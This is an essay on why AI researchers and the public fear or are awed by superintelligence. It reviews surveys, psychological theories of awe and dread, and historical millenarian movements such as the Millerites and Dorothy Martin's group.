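On 22 September the Financial Times reported that several employees of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced models, had taken leave or received professional counselling because of mental health difficulties. The Korean journalist 이 (2026) summarises the findings in *“우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”* ("Are we making a monster?"). Four people familiar with the matter mentioned the intense testing before each new release and said the technology was spreading and improving faster than expected. Developers at AI companies were also under strain, and researchers who study AI's dangers complained of anxiety and burnout.

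Overwork and dread are hard to separate, because faster progress means both more models to test and more to fear. Long hours under a deadline can exhaust people in any job. The "several" employees who went on leave may also be no more than one would find in any organisation of that size under similar pressure. It would help to know when they went on leave and what helped them return. If they recovered once a round of testing was over, overwork is the likelier cause. If a quiet month and a holiday made no difference because they still expected the next model to be worse, that would look much more like dread.

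Resignations are also a poor measure of how many people are frightened. According to 不懂经, the eight people New York Magazine interviewed left in different years and for different reasons. Some feared loss of control, some objected to military work, and some thought they could study unemployment better from outside. Many had joined because they already knew about the danger, but then lost trust in the companies' leaders. One did not want to take part and planned to resign and more or less tell everybody, but had absolutely no idea what to do after that.

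### What surveys of researchers found

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of AI researchers, which covered 2,778 published authors. On one of its questions about the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5 percent. The mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high numbers. These answers don't suggest widespread panic, but 5 percent is a high chance for an outcome this severe.

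University College London got a different result in 2024 when it asked researchers an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam describes the results in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Over 4,000 researchers from universities, companies and governments in more than 90 countries took part. The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand, including one that read, "Nothing, it's just a software." Only 3.4 percent of the answers, around 126, concerned existential risk, compared with 10.6 percent for malicious use, 9.9 percent for other misuse, 8.8 percent for misinformation and 7.1 percent for jobs.

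The 3.4 percent figure for existential risk depends partly on how the team drew its categories. The team also labeled 4.0 percent of answers as being about alignment and control, 2.0 percent about superintelligent or sentient systems, and 1.0 percent about humans losing agency or meaning. A fear that a misaligned AI will take over could have been placed in any of these four categories. Even if no answer appeared in more than one of them, together they would cover only about a tenth of all answers. The shares for all the topics add up to roughly 137 percent, so the team evidently gave many answers more than one label, and the 3.4 percent seems to include people who mentioned existential risk alongside something else.

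These surveys are old by the standards of the field. In 2024, 1 percent of the answers expressed a worry that AI progress might stall. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That suggests wide unease, but researchers, like the public, can want a slowdown without fearing extinction. The figure also combines slowing and stopping, which are very different proposals, so it is a poor measure of how alarmed the researchers are.

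### Why the answers differ so much

The same researcher could, without contradicting herself, be among the 96.6 percent who didn't bring up existential risk in the University College London survey and the third to a half who gave it at least a 10 percent chance in the AI Impacts survey. For example, someone who is nearly certain that criminals will misuse AI this year, and who puts a 10 percent chance on extinction this century, may well write "criminals" when University College London asks what worries her most and "10 percent" when AI Impacts asks for the probability of extinction.

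Open questions miss worries that people have but don't think of first, or feel silly writing down. Questions that name the danger suggest it to people and collect a number even from those who had never considered it. The exact wording can also matter a good deal, as it did in the AI Impacts survey. A pollster could measure how much of the gap comes from the type of question by randomly giving half of one group of researchers the open question and the other half the prompted one.

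Neither survey measured dread. University College London came closer by asking about worry. Karanam says the question was about what keeps researchers up at night, though neither survey included a question about sleep.

The people who answered also differ from Coxon's colleagues. The AI Impacts survey was open to anyone who had published in certain venues, and the London sample was even broader. Most of these researchers probably don't work at the few companies building the largest models, so both surveys could have missed it even if everyone at Anthropic were terrified. Karanam reports that the share naming existential risk was about the same in industry as in academia, but "industry" includes many firms that will never train such a model.

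In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, but it doesn't predict extinction. The signatories' comments vary in tone. Stephanie Chan kept being surprised by the speed of progress however often she updated her predictions, while Laura Weidinger compared AI to electricity and wanted its makers to be intentional about it. The signatories work at the companies this section is about, but they chose themselves, and employees who thought the concern overblown didn't sign. This bias is stronger in the replies to Coxon, because posting publicly under one's own name takes more conviction than adding it to a list of a thousand.

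So fear of extinction is probably more common at the leading companies than among AI researchers in general. The size of the difference will remain unknown until someone anonymously surveys all the staff of one company.

### Whether the fear is marketing

Sceptics see the warnings as a sales pitch. AI companies have at times advertised the danger of their own technology. On the sceptics' view, a product that could end humanity must be very powerful, so customers and investors should want it. Fortune reports this suspicion in its account of the resignation, while Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

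Coxon wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". He told Mills that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested and had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He did still hold shares in OpenAI, which he had just accused of gambling with people's lives. On the sceptics' theory, that accusation might raise the price of those shares, but this seems an unlikely motive for making it. Thomas said he would burn his own shares "in a heartbeat" for a 1 percent better chance of survival. Such an offer is easy to make before anyone accepts it, and Team Zeteo asked whether he would really do it once Anthropic's share sale brought in billions.

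Several kinds of evidence would help to tell sincere fear from performance:

- **Private remarks.** A marketer should sound more alarmed in public than in private. Coxon claims that executives do the reverse. Internal messages that came out in a lawsuit or a leak could show whether he is right.
- **Timing.** Warnings that cluster around product launches and funding rounds look like publicity. Warnings that follow alarming test results, whatever the company happens to be selling that week, look more like fear.
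- **Cost.** People who are performing avoid paying much for it. Giving up shares or a career counts for more than a post, although someone who resigns may also gain fame or a better job.
- **Choices nobody was meant to see.** Someone who privately stops saving for retirement is probably not doing it for the company's share price.

The researchers look sincere on most of these counts. The staff at the UK institute have no product to sell, and people who take sick leave don't usually want it in a newspaper. Some of the employees in Mills's November report wanted their companies to stop training new models, which would wreck the business. The case that the companies' leaders are sincere is weaker, because they gain from looking both responsible and powerful, and they have kept building AI.

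A company can also benefit from fear that its staff really feel. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports Coxon's view that Anthropic was racing to superintelligence because it believed it was the only responsible lab. Coxon also told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead. If he is right, sincere fear can speed up the thing people are afraid of.

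### Whether it is a group ideology

Other critics accept that the fear is sincere but say that people who read the same websites and work in the same few offices learn it from one another. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) that the race to build human-level AI grew out of a cluster of related ideologies, including effective altruism, and that its supporters use talk of safety to escape accountability. Karanam says the language of existential risk came from "a niche, Silicon Valley ideology" before it became more mainstream.

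That probably explains some of it. Hutchinson belongs to such a community, and people tend to worry about what their friends worry about. But so many researchers in the AI Impacts survey took the risk seriously that they are unlikely to all belong to one Californian subculture.

If colleagues spread the fear, as the critics believe, new employees should grow more afraid as they make friends at work, whatever the models can do. If the evidence causes it, as the frightened researchers believe, fear should jump after striking results, both among new employees and among equally skilled people outside the culture who see the same results. Coxon's account fits both explanations, because during his three years in the industry the models improved enormously and he was surrounded by people who talked about doom. A company could settle much of this by surveying recruits before their first day and again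 a year later.

Even a clear answer would leave open whether the danger is real. Surgeons mostly learn to worry about infection from other surgeons.

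## Why an imagined superior mind inspires both awe and dread

Even if researchers learn their fear from one another, that doesn't explain why this idea in particular feels as it does. Sam Altman, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, has described a different reaction to the same technology. He gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a question he did not fully understand himself, and the answer was so apt that it briefly stunned him. *Noosemia* (2025), which retells the story, calls this a "wow effect", the surprise of meeting more intelligence in a machine's reply than one expected. Altman had a reason to praise the product he was launching, but many users have told similar stories.

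Psychologists, theologians and risk researchers have tried to explain how one thing can attract and frighten people at once. Few of them had AI in mind, and much of their evidence concerns tornadoes, nuclear reactors and thoughts of death.

### Awe and powerlessness

Dacher Keltner and Jonathan Haidt argued in *Approaching awe, a moral, spiritual, and aesthetic emotion* (2003) that in every clear case of awe, a person perceives something vast and cannot fit it into their existing mental structures. Keltner and Haidt call this inability to fit it in a "need for accommodation". Judgements of threat, beauty, exceptional ability, virtue and the supernatural also affect how pleasant the feeling is. This is why awe, unlike most emotions, can be positive or negative, as a John Templeton Foundation (2018) review points out.

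Superintelligence meets both of Keltner and Haidt's conditions for awe almost by definition. Such a mind is vast, though not in physical size, and it doesn't fit people's existing understanding of minds, because the cleverest ones anyone has met are human. People can admire its exceptional ability, be terrified by the argument that it could cause extinction, or feel both. However, Keltner and Haidt drew their account from earlier writing about awe, and people usually feel awe at something in front of them, whereas for now they can only imagine a superintelligence.

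Amie Gordon and colleagues tested the threatening kind of awe in *The dark side of the sublime* (2017). According to Fradera (2017), in *Feeling awe can sometimes be awful*, they studied reactions to huge storms, the vastness of the universe and learning about historical horrors for the first time. Heart rate and skin conductance showed that threatening awe activated the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for danger. In an experiment with 603 people, those who watched an ominous video of tornadoes reported lower wellbeing afterwards than those who watched a pleasantly awe-inspiring or neutral video.

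People can feel small under a night sky and enjoy it, but data from Gordon's team suggested that awe becomes threatening when people think of themselves as powerless, for instance trapped on the open ocean. Feeling small may also contribute to the sense of threat, judging by *Awe experiences associated with feelings of self-smallness lead to feeling more threatened*, for which 220 people wrote about experiences of awe or happiness.

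Powerlessness fits how Ron Theusch, the truck driver, talks about AI. It fits Jacob Coxon's fear less easily, because he had more influence over AI than almost anyone. He may still have felt powerless against the race between the companies.

The biggest doubt is that findings about tornadoes may not apply to an idea such as a superior mind. Of the 244 experiences of threatening awe that participants recalled in *Strengthened social ties in disasters*, nature caused 184, another person 36, and an idea only 6. Even a stimulus people can see can fail to produce threatening awe. In Negami's study of awe at architecture, a video of a building meant to seem threatening mostly produced pleasant awe.

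Chinese students feel awe mixed with threat more often than American students do, according to an article from HEC Paris. But Gallup's "Worried West" pattern suggests that unease about AI is greater in the West than in China, which is the opposite of what would be expected if the difference in awe governed feelings about AI.

Tully, Longoni and Appel measured awe at AI in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025). In one of their studies, 1,000 people took a 17-question test of knowledge about AI. They then thought about the AI behind products and services and rated statements like "I have goosebumps and gasp" from 1 to 7. They also rated four fears, including that AI would turn against humans. People who knew less felt more awe and more fear. On average, someone with five fewer correct answers scored about 0.7 points higher on awe and a little under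 half a point higher on fear.

People who knew less about AI also thought it was less capable, so their awe can't have come from a higher opinion of what it can do. They were more likely to say AI seemed magical, which suggests their awe came from not understanding how it worked. In Keltner and Haidt's terms, the need for accommodation seems to have mattered more than vastness.

The study has limits as evidence about superintelligence. People who knew more felt less awe and less fear on average, but that doesn't show that the same individuals felt both. The other three fears were about people losing their humanity, becoming obsolete and losing the ability to connect with one another, so someone could score high without fearing extinction. People who felt more awe at AI also tended to want to use it more, which is not how people treat something they dread.

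AI doesn't always inspire awe. *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* (Petrova, 2026) reports experiments in which people felt less awe at a work of art when they believed AI had made it. Perhaps a painting impresses people partly because they know how hard it would be for a person to paint.

### The holy, and blessings from an algorithm

In *The Idea of the Holy* (1917), the German theologian Rudolf Otto described God as a *mysterium tremendum et fascinans*, a mystery that makes people tremble and draws them in. Otto thought the two responses belonged together because both come from meeting something wholly unlike oneself. *Blessed by the algorithm* (Singler, 2020) recounts how the scholar Robert Geraci later applied the phrase to AI. Geraci argued that a god has inspired this mix of awe and fear at some times in history, and that AI can inspire it now.

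Singler also cites Randall Reed, who notes that people often imagine superintelligence with three traditional attributes of God: unlimited power, unlimited knowledge and presence everywhere. Its goodness, however, is in doubt. In the argument that superintelligence could cause human extinction, the mind has something like those three attributes but no particular concern for people, so it lacks the goodness that is a believer's main reason to trust God.

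Not everyone who imagines such a system accepts the comparison to a god. Mitchell Howe wrote about the Sysop, a hypothetical AI that would run the world on humanity's behalf. He objected that the Sysop, which might never exist, would expect no worship and would take orders from mortals.

To see how people outside these circles talk, Singler collected every tweet she could find from September 2014 to October 2019 that used the phrase "blessed by the algorithm", 181 in all. Some came from musicians and video makers whose work had suddenly found an audience, and others from people pleased with what Spotify had played them. The best known quoted a Lyft driver who said he was blessed by the algorithm because the software had sent him good jobs all day. Keith Coleman, the Twitter executive who overheard him, had "an eerie feeling" that the phrase might catch on.

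The people who tweeted this treated an opaque system as though it had intentions and could single them out. Some wrote of "algorithm gods" or of praying before an upload. Singler thinks this opacity may add to the impression that there is a will behind the software, particularly among people whose income depends on it. *Comment by Evolvi to Singler* (2023) similarly notes that the phrase gives AI a quasi-magical character.

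The tweets show almost none of the terror Otto described, though. Singler found only seven over the same five years from people who felt "cursed by the algorithm", possibly because "blessed" was already a popular word online, while few people announce that they are cursed. Many of the tweets were also jokes, and a recommendation system is not much like a superintelligence. Singler argues that jokes and metaphors can still shape belief, but tweets can't show what the Lyft driver felt. The study is good evidence that people talk about software in religious terms, but it offers little evidence that they fear it.

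### Dread risk and unknown risk

In the 1970s, the risk researchers Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied which features of a hazard alarm people. They asked people to rate technologies and activities on qualities such as whether those exposed had chosen the risk and whether it could kill many at once. The ratings tended to rise and fall together in two groups, known as dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk covers hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, while unknown risk covers those that seem new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood by science.

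Slovic used the two factors as the axes of a map. Nuclear reactor accidents fell in the corner high on both, and bicycles fell near the opposite corner. *Laypeople and Experts risk perception of Cloud Computing Services* (2015) says that the public and the media are very likely to discuss a hazard that ranks high on both factors.

Superintelligence should be placed close to the reactor accidents. Loss of control is central to the argument that it could cause human extinction, which would be the most catastrophic and fatal outcome possible, and no scientist has ever observed such a system. This placement follows from the definitions, not from anyone's ratings. AI as a whole is harder to place because the term also covers spam filters and navigation apps.

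Researchers have taken the same general approach to AI. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that people's overall valuation of AI depended on how risky and how beneficial they thought it was, while how likely they thought the developments were made no real difference. This resembles the case of a student who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 2 percent and still can't sleep. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that academic AI experts saw lower risks than the public did. This fits the idea that unknown risks are more frightening, since experts find the technology less mysterious, but they may also have been defending their own field.

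Both studies mention that, for many technologies, the more risk people see in them, the less useful people think they are. Somebody like Jonathan Liu, who expects either utopia or extinction, should therefore be unusual, but his view is consistent with awe theory.

The map's explanation of dread is partly circular. One of the original questions asked whether people could think about a hazard calmly or felt great dread of it "on the level of a gut reaction", so it is unsurprising that the factor containing this question is associated with alarm. The factors are also less stable than the map suggests. *Public health crisis as a stress test* applied nine standard measures to COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them, and the answers didn't always group into dread and the unknown. And because the factors describe hazards, a high rating for superintelligence wouldn't mean that anyone dreads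 it.

### The terror of death

Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed terror management theory in the 1980s from the idea that people, unlike other animals, know they will die. According to the theory, this knowledge could paralyse people, but they manage their fear by believing in a culture that gives life meaning and will outlast them, and by feeling that they matter within it.

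If this is right, extinction is worse than an individual death because it also takes away the children, country or body of work that a dying person can take comfort in leaving behind. Michelle Hutchinson grieves for her son, whose survival, on this theory, would normally help make her own death bearable.

If the theory is right, reminding people of death should make them defend their culture more strongly. In a well-known 1994 experiment, American students showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one if they had first written about their own death rather than another topic. Many similar results followed.

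About twenty laboratories then repeated the 1994 experiment with more than 1,500 people in a project called Many Labs 4. Some followed advice from the original researchers and others worked out the details themselves, but neither group found the effect. Supporters of the theory objected that the project included laboratories with fewer participants than its own published plan required, and that without them the effect appeared in the expert-advised group. A reanalysis that selected the data in many different ways still found mostly evidence against the effect.

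This undermines the theory's claim that a reminder of death sets off a particular defence, though it doesn't show that people are unafraid of death. Without that claim, the theory is a truism. It is therefore a poor basis for explaining why frightened people cling to their company, their politics or their friends online. Without results from a direct test, applying it to superintelligence is conjecture based on a shaky finding. A simple test would have some people write about AI ending humanity, some about their own death and some about a visit to the dentist, and then have all of them judge the same essays.

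### Not knowing

People with a high intolerance of uncertainty find it very hard to bear not knowing what will happen, even when a bad outcome is unlikely. They may suffer more while waiting for a medical result than after getting bad news.

Experts disagree enormously about p(doom), and nobody can say when, or whether, superintelligence will arrive. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a psychiatric review, connects fear for humanity's survival with threats that are difficult to predict, influence or control. Jo writes that such fears can grow from imagined scenarios, news stories and expert warnings, without any frightening encounter with AI itself. People who tolerate uncertainty poorly and tend to interpret unclear events as catastrophes would be most vulnerable.

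That is plausible, but Jo's review contains no new data and draws mostly on research about anxiety in general. Intolerance of uncertainty also does not explain awe, and it does not easily explain dread in people who are nearly certain of disaster. If uncertainty were the whole problem, becoming convinced that everyone will die should reduce dread.

An experiment could separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of the size of the risk. Half the participants would read that experts agree on a 10 percent chance of extinction, and the other half would read that experts' estimates range from 0 to 90 percent, with an average of 10. If intolerance of uncertainty drives the dread, people who score high on it should feel considerably more dread after reading the second version than the first.

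### Human uniqueness and the monster

A superior mind can also hurt people's pride. Many people think that reasoning, humour or creativity sets humans apart, and a machine that is better at all of them threatens this belief even if it never harms anyone. Jo treats worry about the boundary between humans and machines as a form of AI anxiety separate from fear of catastrophe.

*Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025) found that people who believed more strongly in human uniqueness were less willing to use generative AI at work. Overall, attitudes were mixed and very slightly positive.

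Machines that cross the boundary can also attract people. In another experiment by Tully and colleagues, people who knew less about AI were more willing than others to give it tasks that seem to require distinctly human qualities. For other tasks, people who knew more about AI were more willing. The researchers think that a machine doing something "human" looks like magic to people who don't know how it works. So whether people react to such a machine with wonder or resentment may depend on what they believe about humans and what they know about machines.

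Still, refusing to work with a chatbot is very different from dreading the end of the world. People can be terrified of dying, or of others dying, whether or not they think humans have souls that no machine could match. The threat to human uniqueness probably has more to do with the fear of having no place in the world, as Elaine Ryan's clients do, than with Hutchinson's fear for her son.

In a 1996 essay, the literary scholar Jeffrey Jerome Cohen proposed seven theses about monsters, including that they embody the anxieties of the culture that invents them, always escape, and appear when familiar categories break down. *Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Tlili, 2025) applies these theses to AI. A system that does something its makers never intended has escaped in Cohen's sense, and one that writes poems does not fit neatly into the category of author or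 tool.

Tlili words one of the theses as "Fear of the Monster Is Really a Fear of the Self". On this reading, people who fear a biased AI are uncomfortable about their own prejudices, since the AI learned from them, and people who fear losing control to AI doubt their own independence and judgement. The idea extends easily to fear of extinction, since a clever being that destroys whatever obstructs its goals resembles humanity as other species have experienced it. Cohen's own sixth thesis was slightly different: fear of the monster is really a kind of desire. This is closer to Otto's fascination, and to the attitude of engineers who fear superintelligence but keep building it.

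Tlili offers an interpretation without data, and it is hard to think of any data that would count against it, because it treats fear of AI as a reflection of people's anxieties and love of AI as a reflection of their aspirations. Even if the fear does reflect people's anxieties, that does not show that the fear is mistaken. People who know how badly humans have treated weaker species may have learned something true about what powerful minds can do.

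### Feelings about the singularity itself

Most of the AI research described so far concerns products that people can already use. In *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) asked about the technological singularity, which is much closer to superintelligence. It is the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself. They wrote that studies focusing on the singularity were "virtually nonexistent".

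In one study, 159 American participants rated statements from 1 to 5. Fear, measured with items such as "I fear for future generations if the technological singularity comes to reality", averaged 3.38, a little above the midpoint. Positive feelings averaged 2.61, a little below it. People expected bad consequences (3.67) more than good ones (3.01). These averages don't amount to terror. The sample was also small, recruited from a paid research website and mostly left-leaning, so it can't represent the country.

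People who felt more fear tended to have fewer positive feelings, with a correlation of −0.58. This link is fairly strong, but some people could still feel both. The questionnaire couldn't identify awe. It measured whether the singularity made people feel good or optimistic, and a person can feel awe without feeling either.

In the paper's simple correlations, fear of AI went with a worse opinion of it, but in the statistical model, which accounts for other feelings, fear went with a better opinion. This reversal is more likely a statistical artifact than a sign of awe, in which some people fear AI because it impresses them. A model can reverse the sign of a link when two of its measures overlap as much as these do.

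### If AI became familiar but no safer

Suppose that in ten years everyone has worked with very capable AI systems every day, and the chance of catastrophe is the same as it is now. The theories make different predictions about what people would feel.

| Explanation | How far researchers have tested it on AI | What people would feel once AI was familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Awe | Measured for AI in products by Tully and colleagues; the experiments on threatening awe used other subjects | Less wonder and less terror, once people had revised their idea of what a mind can be |
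| The holy | Only through how people talk, by Singler | Both, for as long as the machine stayed mysterious |
| Dread risk and unknown risk | General ratings of risk and benefit, but no placement of superintelligence on the map | Less alarm at its strangeness, but as much at its deadliness |
| Terror management | No test | About the same terror as before, since extinction would still threaten whatever was meant to outlast them |
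| Intolerance of uncertainty | Argued by Jo from research on other anxieties | Continuing anxiety among people who can't bear an open question |
| Human uniqueness | Willingness to use AI at work | Relief if they found a new quality to call uniquely human, otherwise more hurt |
| The monster as mirror | Interpretation only | Fear of some new monster, or of the same one in another shape |

The evidence is thin, but it suggests that wonder fades sooner than fear as people become familiar with AI. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) used software to label the emotions that users expressed over time. Amazement peaked in the first month, while nervousness declined only slightly and confusion grew. In the study by Coelho and colleagues, neither people who used AI more nor people who could program were significantly less afraid of the singularity. YouGov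 found more concern about extinction among AI users than among non-users.

People who scored well on the knowledge test by Tully and colleagues were less afraid, which points the other way, though knowing how AI works is different from using it every day. Staff at the leading AI companies know the technology well and use it heavily, and many of them are frightened, but they may have taken the job because the subject already gripped them.

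A better study would follow the same people for several years and ask separately about awe, dread and p(doom). If awe fell sharply while dread held steady, that would favor the two-factor map over the theory of awe. Repeating the questions just before and after each major model release would also help, because people may not stay familiar with systems that keep changing.

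## Comparison with millenarian expectation

Long before computers, millenarians expected the world as they knew it to end soon, and many looked forward to it. They usually believed that a perfected order would follow the catastrophe, at least for some people. Critics often say that people who fear superintelligence have revived this belief with a machine in place of God. Even a close resemblance would not show whether the danger is real, but it could help explain what the fear is like.

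### Cohn's five criteria

In the best-known definition, by the British historian Norman Cohn, millenarian movements expect a salvation that is collective, terrestrial, imminent, total and miraculous. After the Second World War, Cohn interrogated members of the SS in Vienna and met refugees who had fled the Red Army. According to CDAMM's *Norman Cohn*, an entry in a dictionary of apocalyptic movements, he concluded that totalitarian regimes could not have committed many of their crimes without ideological fanaticism. In *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), he looked for the roots of such fanaticism in medieval Europe, where preachers told poor and uprooted people that the end was near.

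Cohn used "collective" to mean that the faithful would enjoy salvation as a group. Human extinction would also be collective, but it would kill everyone, whatever they believed, including people who had worked on AI safety.

"Terrestrial" means on earth, not in heaven. The term fits Michelle Hutchinson's fear, which is for her son's life rather than his soul.

"Imminent" means both soon and sudden. The term fits Jacob Coxon, who spoke of the end of the decade, and the many effective altruists who think in terms of a decade or two. It fits less well for a researcher who puts a 10 percent chance on extinction this century.

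In millenarian expectation, a "total" change makes life on earth perfect rather than only improving it. Extinction is as complete as a change can be, but it does not fit this definition because it would not make life perfect.

Cohn used "miraculous" to mean that supernatural powers bring the change about or help with it. A superintelligence would not fit this definition, because engineers would build it out of chips and electricity. Critics can fairly reply that a mind with almost unlimited power and knowledge plays the part of a god in the story, even if it is not supernatural.

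The fear of extinction therefore meets two of the five criteria fairly well and the others partly or not at all. The bigger mismatch is that all the criteria describe a kind of salvation, and a person who expects everyone to die does not expect to be saved.

### Ruin and paradise

People who expect superintelligence to bring paradise are much closer to Cohn's believers. The sociologist James Hughes describes several of them in *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that in 2045 machine intelligence would transform human life beyond recognition and that people would be able to move their minds into machines. Some call this the "Techno-rapture", after the Christian belief that God will lift the righteous out of a suffering world. The roboticist Hans Moravec described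 a fate for those left behind, in which humans who stayed too long on "slow Earth" might in effect be eaten by faster minds that wanted their matter and energy.

Most of these enthusiasts angrily reject the comparison with religion and say they are extrapolating from trends. Kurzweil had more of a sense of humour about it. His book *The Singularity Is Near* includes a picture of him holding a sign with the title on it, like a street prophet.

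Hughes found that few religions foretell an end without redemption. Even in the Norse myth of Ragnarok, in which gods and humans are defeated and the earth is destroyed, a new earth appears and a few survivors live on it in peace. In his account, the idea that history could end with nothing after it became popular only in more secular times, and people have kept adding to the list of ways it could happen since the first nuclear weapons. Hutchinson's dread belongs to this more recent tradition.

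Many people in AI, including Jonathan Liu, take both ruin and utopia seriously as possible outcomes. These are alternatives, unlike the tribulation and paradise of Christian expectation, which come in sequence. The believer sees suffering as a stage on the way to something better, which can make it easier to bear. If Liu's ruin happens, his utopia never will, so the hope of paradise cannot console anyone for the catastrophe.

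### The Millerites

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist layman in upstate New York, used the Bible to calculate the date of Christ's return. A verse in the book of Daniel says that the sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. Miller took each day to mean a year, counted from 457 BC and arrived at about 1843. By then he had more than fifty thousand followers, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. They expected Christ to take them to heaven and cleanse the earth of sin by fire, according to the Adventist website Ask An Adventist Friend.

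The first predicted dates passed, including 21 March 1844. One follower then argued from verses in Habakkuk and Leviticus that there had to be a "tarrying time" of seven months and ten days, according to Christian History Institute's *American Adventism*. Patheos' *The Great Disappointment of William Miller* credits the final date to Samuel Snow, who settled on 22 October, the tenth day of the seventh month in a calendar of the Karaite Jews. Miller took some persuading but was eventually overjoyed, saying, "I am almost home."

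Grace Communion International's *Church history* estimates that as many as 100,000 people gathered on hillsides, in meadows and in meeting places on the day itself. They were joyful at first and became anxious only after dark, when Christ still had not come. By midnight, they were afraid that the world might go on. People who dread superintelligence, by contrast, want the world to go on. If nothing terrible has happened by 2045, when her son will be a grown man, Hutchinson will be relieved.

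Most of the Millerites were completely disillusioned. According to Christianity Today's *American Adventism* (1999), many turned against Miller, who died almost forgotten in 1849, and many left Christianity altogether. One small group in New England decided that Miller had been right about the time but wrong about the place, because Christ had cleansed a sanctuary in heaven, a claim nobody could check. The Seventh-day Adventists, who came out of the Millerite movement, still flourish, so the few Millerites who kept their faith are easier to find today than those who lost it.

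Snow moved the date because he read different verses, not because of anything he had observed in the world. AI forecasters also move their dates, and whether they are doing what Snow did depends on their reasons. A forecaster who pushes a date back because new models improved more slowly than expected is learning from evidence.

### Dorothy Martin's flying saucers

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, wrote down messages she believed came from extraterrestrials. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and flying saucers would rescue her and her followers beforehand. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a physician at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. To prepare for the journey, the group practised a password ("I left my hat at home") and removed all metal from their clothes.

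No saucer came. Early on the morning of the 21st, Martin received a new message that God had called off the flood because her little group had spread so much light. The members, who had been turning reporters away, now contacted the newspapers themselves.

The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter had joined the group by posing as believers, along with paid observers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) they wrote that the failed prophecy had made the most committed members more eager to win converts. They attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when what they believe clashes with what they know. Someone who has lost a job over a prophecy, and whose friends all believe it, may find it easier to explain the failure away than to admit it. Each new convert makes the belief feel a little safer. The psychologists thought this could also explain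 the Millerites.

The story became a standard explanation of why believers are stubborn. Applied to AI, it suggests that frightened researchers will warn people more insistently if the catastrophe doesn't come.

Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, read Festinger's newly unsealed papers and argues in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. The theory fits only if Martin's group recruited little before the prophecy failed and a lot afterwards. But in August Charles Laughead had sent an announcement to more than fifty editors and publishers. The book says that none of them printed it, though Kelly found it in the September issue of a magazine. The psychologists also judged similar scenes differently depending on the date. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell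 her cemetery lots, and they treated this as part of a period with little recruiting. On 18 December she lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and they presented this as an example of vigorous recruiting.

The notes also show how much the psychologists interfered. One of the paid observers faked messages from space. Martin's followers believed Riecken had great spiritual importance and called him Brother Henry. On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it, then went outside and told Laughead that he was struggling with his faith. Laughead begged him not to give up. Riecken came back in looking ecstatic and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin then brightened and began to write the message about the cancelled flood.

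By Christmas Day, another observer could see no recruiting. The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up, and she never defended the prophecy in the twenty-four volumes of her later teachings.

Kelly's evidence of manipulation is very strong, because it comes from the researchers' own notes. The claim that the belief died is a little weaker, because Martin's remark to the magazine may have been a way of saving face, and Kelly found no record that the Laugheads ever formally recanted. The historian Aaron Gulyas, quoted in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, points out that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the failure. He also doubts that a flawed study does much damage to the idea of cognitive dissonance.

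Still, this was the most famous case of believers becoming more committed after a failed prophecy, and other researchers mostly did not find this in other groups. Kelly cites studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses, in which preaching did not increase after failed prophecies and sometimes decreased. He adds that scholars overestimate how often such groups survive, because defunct ones are harder to study.

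Some of the people who worry most about AI had also relied on the book. *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a post on the online rational-thinking forum LessWrong, notes that the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, used the book as a source for an essay on group beliefs. A comment on the post says that Festinger's team, as Kelly portrays them, are an even better example of the theory than the saucer group, because the team won converts to their prediction after it had failed.

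If a feared decade passes without catastrophe, most frightened people will probably gradually abandon the belief, and a few will find a reason to keep it. This prediction is based on groups that had predicted a specific day. Few AI researchers have done so, and a person who gave a 10 percent chance of extinction by 2036 will not have been proved wrong when 2037 comes. The fear will therefore probably fade more slowly than it did in those groups.

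### Borrowed forms

Robert Geraci makes the fullest case that talk of AI derives its structure from religion. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he compares it with early Jewish and Christian hopes that God would overthrow the oppressors, make a perfect new world and raise the righteous in glorified bodies. Writers on AI also promise a new world and new bodies, but they expect evolution or technological progress to bring them about instead of God.

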